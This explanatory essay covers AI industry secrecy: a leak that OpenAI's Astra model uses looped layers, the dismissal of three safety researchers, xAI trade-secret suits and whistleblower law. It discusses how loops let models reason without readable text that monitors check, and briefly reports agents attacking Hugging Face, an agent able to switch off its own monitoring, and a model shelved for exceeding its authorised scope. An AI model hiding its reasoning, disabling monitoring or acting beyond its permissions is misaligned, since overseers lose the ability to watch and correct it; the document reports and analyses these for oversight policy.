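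The Chinese models' designs look more like the published work than like anything in the leak. The report said that OpenAI had used loops, but apparently didn't say how many passes Astra makes or which layers it repeats. Both Chinese models make two passes, as Nanbeige's model and Loopie do. This is only modest evidence, because two is the fewest passes a looped model can make, and a cautious engineer would probably start there. Researchers were still arguing about the best number in October, when *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) reported that small models kept improving up to four passes.

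Other groups had clearly started before the leak. FaceMind submitted a paper on looped models of the physical world on 16 June 2026, and its founder says he began exploring the design around 2022. Nanbeige's model was public by the end of July. Developers of small models also had their own reason to try looping, since their users often run models on computers with little memory. But this shows only that SenseTime and Z.ai could also have started before the leak.

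The date of Z.ai's experiment with the 30-billion-parameter model would help to settle the question. If Z.ai ran it before September, the leak did not start the project. The leak could still have influenced Z.ai's next steps, because a good result at 30 billion parameters doesn't guarantee one at 750 billion. Loopie, described as the largest looped model when the leak appeared, had 20 billion. Z.ai was about to use the method in a flagship almost forty times that size, and the studies on larger budgets were discouraging. It was therefore valuable to learn that OpenAI had judged the method worthwhile for a leading model, even though the leak added no technical detail to the published research.

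OpenAI's reply made this news more believable. An anonymous source can be wrong, but OpenAI's own researchers confirmed to competitors that the loops existed by saying they had limited them. Judge Warren similarly made Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb more believable in 1979, when he wrote that it was more accurate than anything in print.

Most likely, SenseTime and Z.ai built on published research, and the leak gave Z.ai some extra confidence to use loops in its largest model. The leak probably made little difference to Loop-9B, because Nanbeige and Loopie had already shown that loops worked in models of roughly that size. If this explanation is right, the leak might have led Z.ai to use loops in GLM-5.4 weeks or months earlier, or it might have had no effect. OpenAI itself revealed much more about o1 when it announced how that model was trained.

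### Objecting in public

The leak gave outsiders a chance to object before Astra reached the public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Tech Brew reports that Greenblatt warned the change could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, noted that investigators had reconstructed July's attack on Hugging Face by reading the agents' chains of thought.

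Their objections may have prompted Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4, which gave the first public limit on Astra's depth. The objections did not delay the model, which OpenAI rolled out to ChatGPT Plus subscribers that Friday.

Several critics worried less about Astra itself than about competitors, who they feared would copy the technique and take it further now that OpenAI had made it respectable. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. But competitors could copy OpenAI's decision only if they knew about it, and every article that criticised the decision also publicised it. Pachocki blamed the reporting for the risk of a race, while Mint's columnist blamed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for releasing the model.

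Z.ai's plans suggest that the critics were right to worry. According to Sina, the company intends to make its models larger and their loops deeper. It also presented its shorter chains of thought as an improvement. That may well be true for customers, who pay for fewer words, but supervisors have less of the model's reasoning to read.

Secrecy would not have protected much here, because anyone who wanted to build a looped model already had the papers, the code and several working examples. The leak may have shortened OpenAI's advantage by some weeks and encouraged at least one competitor, but the public also learned that a leading company had adopted a design its own staff had warned about fourteen months earlier. The case for secrecy would have been stronger if the technique had been new, because competitors would have learned more from the leak.

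The joint statement of July 2025 did not address this problem. If OpenAI had followed the statement's recommendation and publicly documented the decision to use loops, competitors would have learned as much as they did from the leak. OpenAI could have told only outside evaluators, but AI companies are reluctant to share architectures even with them. Anthropic's agreement with METR, for example, excludes that information.

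A company could instead publish how much unwritten reasoning its model can do, but not how the model does it. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, favours tracking a model's opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps it can take without passing through readable text. A competitor who learned that this depth was 200 layers couldn't tell whether the model had 200 separate layers or a loop. The measure also covers designs that pass unreadable data from one word to the next through an entire text. For those designs, a limit on the depth per word would offer little protection.

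Pachocki's "factor of two" is a crude version of such a figure. To answer Greenblatt, OpenAI would also have to say how deep the model could go if someone increased the number of passes. An ordinary model has no such setting, so a company that published a higher maximum depth would reveal that its model had loops. Experts also disagree about what depth would be safe. Geoffrey Irving, who has asked specialists in the theory of computation, says that a limit has to be very low to prevent much hidden reasoning, and that one in the hundreds is "a fake bound".

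## Insiders: dismissals, lawsuits and confidentiality agreements

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after searching for the source of the news report about Astra's looped design. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. They deny sharing any with outsiders, and nobody has publicly shown that they leaked anything. A year earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI sued an engineer, alleging that the engineer had copied its files before leaving for OpenAI. Whistleblower laws give some protection to insiders who report danger or lawbreaking to the authorities, but not to someone who simply publishes a training method.

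### Reporters, rivals, assessors and the public

How much a disclosure harms a company depends on who receives it. A rival can use a method immediately, but has a strong incentive to keep it from other rivals. A reporter usually wants a fact that readers will understand, such as the use of loops in Astra, and once it is published, every rival can learn it. Outside assessors, who examine a company's models for danger, normally promise confidentiality, so what they learn stays secret unless one of them breaks that promise.

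| Recipient | Case | What changed hands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press | The Information's unnamed source on Astra, 2026 | The fact that the model uses loops |
| Rival | Xuechen Li, whom xAI accuses of taking its secrets to OpenAI, 2025 | Code and documents, according to xAI |
| Outside researchers or assessors | Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 | A brainstorming document, according to him |
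| Public | An unknown person who posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, 2023 | A finished model |

In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of LLaMA with researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the files on the forum 4chan. The leak let the public run the model but revealed no secrets about how to build it, because Meta had already described the training method in a paper.

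### The search for the Astra source

Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led the July 2025 joint statement on reading models' chains of thought. Wang was a co-author. The Wall Street Journal's account of their dismissal, which Hindustan Times reprinted, explains how both men came into contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research.

In the summer of 2026 some employees of AI companies were discussing models that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after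 OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak dealt with Greenblatt because of July's attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit, investigated the attack and hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, according to his own post, reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He wrote to Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI staff had already argued over how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak feared that METR would get too little access.

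The Information published its article on 1 September. Within weeks OpenAI announced internally that it was investigating the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked for the Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had set their chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

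OpenAI suspected that the researchers had given sensitive information to Greenblatt and that he had passed it to The Information, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI*. Greenblatt says that the researchers never sent him sensitive information and that he never shares confidential information with reporters. METR has since hired him.

### OpenAI's reasons and the researchers' reply

In its first statement, OpenAI said that the three had mishandled information "outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* noted that OpenAI did not say what information they had mishandled or how. All three say they never received a written explanation.

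Korbak and Balesni say they were given different reasons orally. Korbak says a manager told him he had breached the company's trust by talking to a third party through unsanctioned channels. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he was told he had been, in The Free Press Journal's wording, "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations".

Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, but it had not. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

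On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's leadership. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* lists the recipients as board members and three of the company's safety and advisory bodies. The researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. According to the letter, quoted by Associated Press (2026), Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before he shared anything.

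OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the three that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to keeping advanced models easy to monitor.

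The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. OpenAI says Signal was not an approved tool, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Suppose that 200 people knew about Astra's loops and one of them was the source. If the source has a 90% chance of using disappearing messages and anyone else has a 60% chance, finding them on someone's phone raises the chance that this person is the source from 0.5% to about 0.75%. The deleted messages might have shown whether the researchers leaked anything, and without them the researchers can't easily prove that they didn't.

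OpenAI may have other, unpublished evidence. The three researchers see the dismissals as a response to their safety work. The timing fits that explanation, but it would also fit an honest investigation that started from the wrong suspect. Investigators who begin with a prominent outside critic and look for employees who talk to him will mostly find safety researchers, even if the source was an engineer with no interest in safety. Balesni was undecided. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as saying that part of him wished it had been only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

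OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private. If the case involves architecture, OpenAI also has a practical reason for silence, since describing the information would disclose some of it. But colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. Martin Hellman had the same problem in the 1970s, when the NSA refused to tell him which subjects in cryptography to avoid. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which could specify the permitted channels and subjects without revealing any secret.

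### Aschenbrenner and the three outside researchers

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks after an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner worked on its "superalignment" team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Izmailov had also worked on that team before moving to research on reasoning. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what information the company thought they had leaked.

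In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures that future AI would require, removed what he considered sensitive, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. If he is right, the document contained a forecast but no method. A company might still want to hide its planning assumptions from competitors, though OpenAI's leaders were already talking publicly about how soon such AI might arrive.

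Aschenbrenner also said that he had earlier sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign spies from stealing its weights and algorithmic secrets, and that this memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI, which accused him of leaking, denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

Aschenbrenner and Balesni both said they had removed sensitive material before sending a document to outside safety researchers. But an author may misjudge what a rival could learn from the rest. In 1940, Louis Turner did not see that his paper described the easiest route to a bomb. A second reader inside the company would reduce the risk of such a mistake. Balesni says he had permission for his exchange with Greenblatt. If that is accurate, he had taken at least part of this precaution.

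### xAI's lawsuits

When insiders disclose research to a rival, the disclosure is usually not published, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from lawsuits. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, who had joined the company in early 2024 as one of about 20 early engineers on its Grok model. The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* reports the company's claims that Li had accepted a job at OpenAI and sold some of his xAI shares back to the company. On the day the last of the roughly $7 million from the sale became available, he allegedly copied confidential documents from his work laptop to a personal system. He resigned three days later.

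xAI also alleges that Li renamed and compressed the files, deleted his browser history and system logs, and then signed a statement that he had kept no copies. It says he later admitted the theft in writing. On 2 September 2025, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order against him, but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The suit against Li and an FBI investigation were still under way in June 2026 (heise online's *AI secrets*).

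xAI claims the files could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of work. The money is hard to judge, but "years" seems doubtful for the methods alone. DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after OpenAI announced it, without OpenAI's recipe. A complete set of working code is worth more than a description of a method, because it also saves a rival the labour of writing and testing the software. But a rival would have to adapt it to its own chips, data and tools, and an engineer who recognised it could report it.

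In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of that case in February 2026. According to Courthouse News, the case involved six former xAI employees besides Li. xAI alleged that two had kept work chats on personal devices and later shared information from them with an unidentified third party. It alleged that another had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. It did not claim that two of the others had taken anything. Lin wrote that xAI might have a case against "a couple of its former employees", but had not made a plausible one against OpenAI.

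xAI tried again, and on 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take its secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Because the claims would have failed even if every allegation was true, she never had to decide whether Li took the files. The ruling therefore doesn't clear Li or establish that nothing reached OpenAI.

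A company in xAI's position has trouble proving more because it can't see what its rival does internally. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, compares such disputes with a 2019 case about self-driving cars. WeRide accused its former chief executive and former head of hardware of copying its source code for a new company, AllRide. AllRide's surprisingly fast progress helped persuade the judge that it had probably used the code.

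Speed is weaker evidence of copying among the largest AI companies, because they already have computers, data and experienced staff, and several of them often pursue the same idea at once. A company that releases a similar method four months after hiring a rival's engineer may have started the work long before he arrived. As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, dated internal records would be much better evidence than the interval between two announcements. A court can order a company to hand over such records, but normally only if the case gets past the stage at which xAI lost.

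### Why engineers can leave

Since 1872 California has refused to enforce contracts that stop people from practising a lawful trade or profession, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business. An engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco can therefore resign on Friday and start at xAI or Anthropic on Monday. Google DeepMind's British non-compete contracts would normally be void in California.

The engineer still has to keep the old employer's trade secrets, wherever he works. He may use his general skill and experience, but not the old employer's files or specific unpublished methods. California courts refuse to bar someone from a new job merely because he would inevitably rely on what he knows. The old employer has to show that the engineer has taken or used a secret, or threatens to.

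The line between an employee's skill and an employer's trade secrets is hard to enforce. Suppose an engineer spent six months on an approach that failed. A record of those failures can be a trade secret, but nobody can expect him to repeat them at his next job. If a colleague there suggests the same approach, he may say that he would try something else first. His new employer then avoids six months of failed work, and his former employer will probably never find out.

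Such moves can be frequent. If 500 engineers know a method, a tenth of them change jobs each year and half of those go to competitors, then someone who knows the method joins a competitor about every two weeks. Most of them may keep the details to themselves, but their new colleagues can still learn something from which experiments they propose and which results don't surprise them.

### What the agreements forbid

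Companies rely on confidentiality agreements to stop employees from disclosing what they remember. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also restricted criticism of the company. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left, OpenAI asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, which would have covered even criticism based entirely on public facts. He refused, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

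OpenAI backed down after the news site Vox reported the terms. It said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity and removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released most former employees from the non-disparagement promises they had already signed, but not from their duty to keep the company's secrets.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal. The signatories accepted that companies' trade secrets deserved protection, and wanted to warn the public about dangers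 without publishing methods.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some reports of danger even when no law has been broken. The protection covers only employees who work for developers of the most advanced models and whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the authority to act.

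This law would have protected a safety researcher at OpenAI who told the attorney general that she thought loops made Astra dangerous, provided she had reasonable cause to expect harm on that scale. It would not have protected her if she had told The Information instead. An engineer who built the loops but had no safety duties would have had to rely on other laws in either case.

Federal trade-secret law has a similar exception for reporting lawbreaking. Since 2016, a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, can't be held liable for the disclosure under trade-secret law. This exception also doesn't cover disclosures to newspapers or outside assessors.

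A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would extend whistleblower protection across the country. It went to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025, and 22 organisations later wrote to the committee's chairman in support. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, argues mainly that AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements discourage people from telling the government, including Congress, what they know, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

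The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation includes a breach of federal law and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. An AI security vulnerability is a weakness that could let someone, such as a foreign government, steal AI technology. The bill might therefore cover an employee who complained, as Aschenbrenner says he did, that a company guarded its secrets badly. It would give people up to six years to bring a claim but would not offer a financial reward for reporting.

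Such laws help only if employees can show why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI safety executive who lost hers in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and an outsider can't tell who is right. Korbak, Balesni and Wang would face the same problem if they claimed retaliation, and would also have to show that the concerns they raised were serious enough for the law to cover.

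### Warnings without recipes

Insiders who have spoken under their own names have mostly published warnings. Kokotajlo and his co-signatories published theirs in 2024. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that some AI researchers thought their products might wipe out humanity. Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote about monitoring and outside oversight. None of them is known to have published a withheld training method.

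This fits their motives. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast does not want to help every laboratory advance faster. Someone who only dislikes secrecy can move to a company or university that publishes more, and someone who wants money can take a better-paid job with a competitor. Anyone who publishes a method in breach of a contract risks a lawsuit, has no whistleblower law to rely on, and is unlikely to be rewarded.

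Laboratories therefore probably have less to fear from insiders publishing their methods than from insiders' short hints and moves to other employers. The spies at Los Alamos gave detailed technical information to one government because they sympathised with it, and the same motive could lead someone at an AI laboratory to disclose much more than a hint. But the spies did not want to publish the information, so a company that only checks whether its methods have become public might miss the most serious leaks.

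### What assessors may see

Outside assessors need inside information, so each one adds to the number of people who could leak it. The added risk can be small. If 2,000 employees already know a secret and ten assessors learn it, that number rises by half a percent. The total leak rate would double only if each assessor were 200 times as likely to talk as an employee.

Assessors who work with competing AI companies could reveal one company's secrets to another, even by accident. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could learn both companies' designs, and a question they ask at one might reveal what they saw at the other. Assessors could reduce this risk by assigning a separate team to each company.

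Anthropic's agreement with METR covers its offices, hardware and internal tools, but not its model architectures. The exclusion makes sense for information that fits into one sentence, but it may prevent METR from checking directly whether the next Claude has a design that hides more of its reasoning, the change that worried Korbak and Balesni. METR can test how the finished model behaves, but would find it harder to tell whether a small increase in the number of passes could make the model much less readable.

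The 1980 panel on cryptography, whose members had no security clearances, had a comparable problem. An AI company could let one or two assessors see an architecture on its premises and report only whether it met an agreed limit. The company would still have to trust them, but much less information would circulate than if it briefed a whole team.

Companies can also restrict what assessors publish. In October OpenAI reported that staff from METR and Redwood had worked inside the company in a pilot assessment of its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. IT之家's *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密，怀疑因推动 AI 透明度被针对* ("Three dismissed OpenAI safety researchers deny leaking and suspect they were targeted for promoting AI transparency") reports that the assessors found many security flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure and that the company blacked out nearly half of the final report.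 OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws.

Companies have good reasons to hide an unfixed flaw, because attackers could exploit it, and so could an AI agent trying to escape supervision. The case is weaker once the flaw is fixed, though a description might still reveal how the company's other defences work. Readers of a partly redacted report can't tell whether the missing text contains such details or merely embarrassing ones. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from the safety documents it requires them to publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without giving the secret away, and keep the full text for five years. Assessors and companies could agree to the same terms.

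Even government investigators complain of redactions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and what he called at least 80 cyber incidents. He alleges in his complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has been transparent, and points to its own technical report and an independent one. No court had tested the allegations when he sued. Unlike an assessor, a state can ask a judge to order disclosure, and the judge can inspect disputed documents privately.

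### Safety research that stays inside

Critics of secrecy also argue that companies withhold research that would make other companies' models safer, and there is some evidence for this. DeepMind researchers said that their employer had held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he said one reason was that the company's many reviews made it hard to publish on every topic he thought important. Neither example shows how much useful safety research goes unpublished, and outsiders could not easily count it.

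In their reply to the three researchers, OpenAI's research leaders cited papers on monitoring models' reasoning, tests that other developers can use freely, and Astra's system card, a public document about the model's abilities and risks, as examples of what the company has published. But they also chose what to publish, so the list can't show what they left out.

Some safety research is hard to publish without revealing company secrets. Suppose a company develops a monitor that reads the numbers a looped model produces at the end of each pass. To publish a useful paper, the company would have to disclose where the loop begins and how many times the model repeats it, and a competitor could learn part of the design from that. Leaving those details out would make it harder for other researchers to check the work or apply it to their own models.

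Much other safety research does not have this problem. If assessors find that an agent can switch off its own monitoring, other companies can look for the same fault without learning how the agent was trained. In its answer to Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI said that every major laboratory had identified the problem of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. That may be a fair objection to suing only one company, but it also strengthens the case for publishing the remedies. In competitive terms, a company loses little by publishing a fix for a common fault, because the fix helps everyone and does little to change who is ahead.

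A company might reply that safety can be a commercial advantage. Customers may prefer an agent that stays within its permissions, and a developer that can supervise a powerful model well may be able to release it sooner. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did not stay reliably within its authorised scope, so a method for fixing this would have been worth a great deal to the company. Companies therefore have a financial reason to withhold the safety research their competitors most need.

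Employees can share some of this research after removing the secrets, as Balesni says he did with his proposal. They also know which logs an assessor should read and which internal test gave a worrying result. Wang fears that staff will now be too scared to tell auditors what is happening. If she is right, METR could miss the important files even with access to everything on a company's servers.
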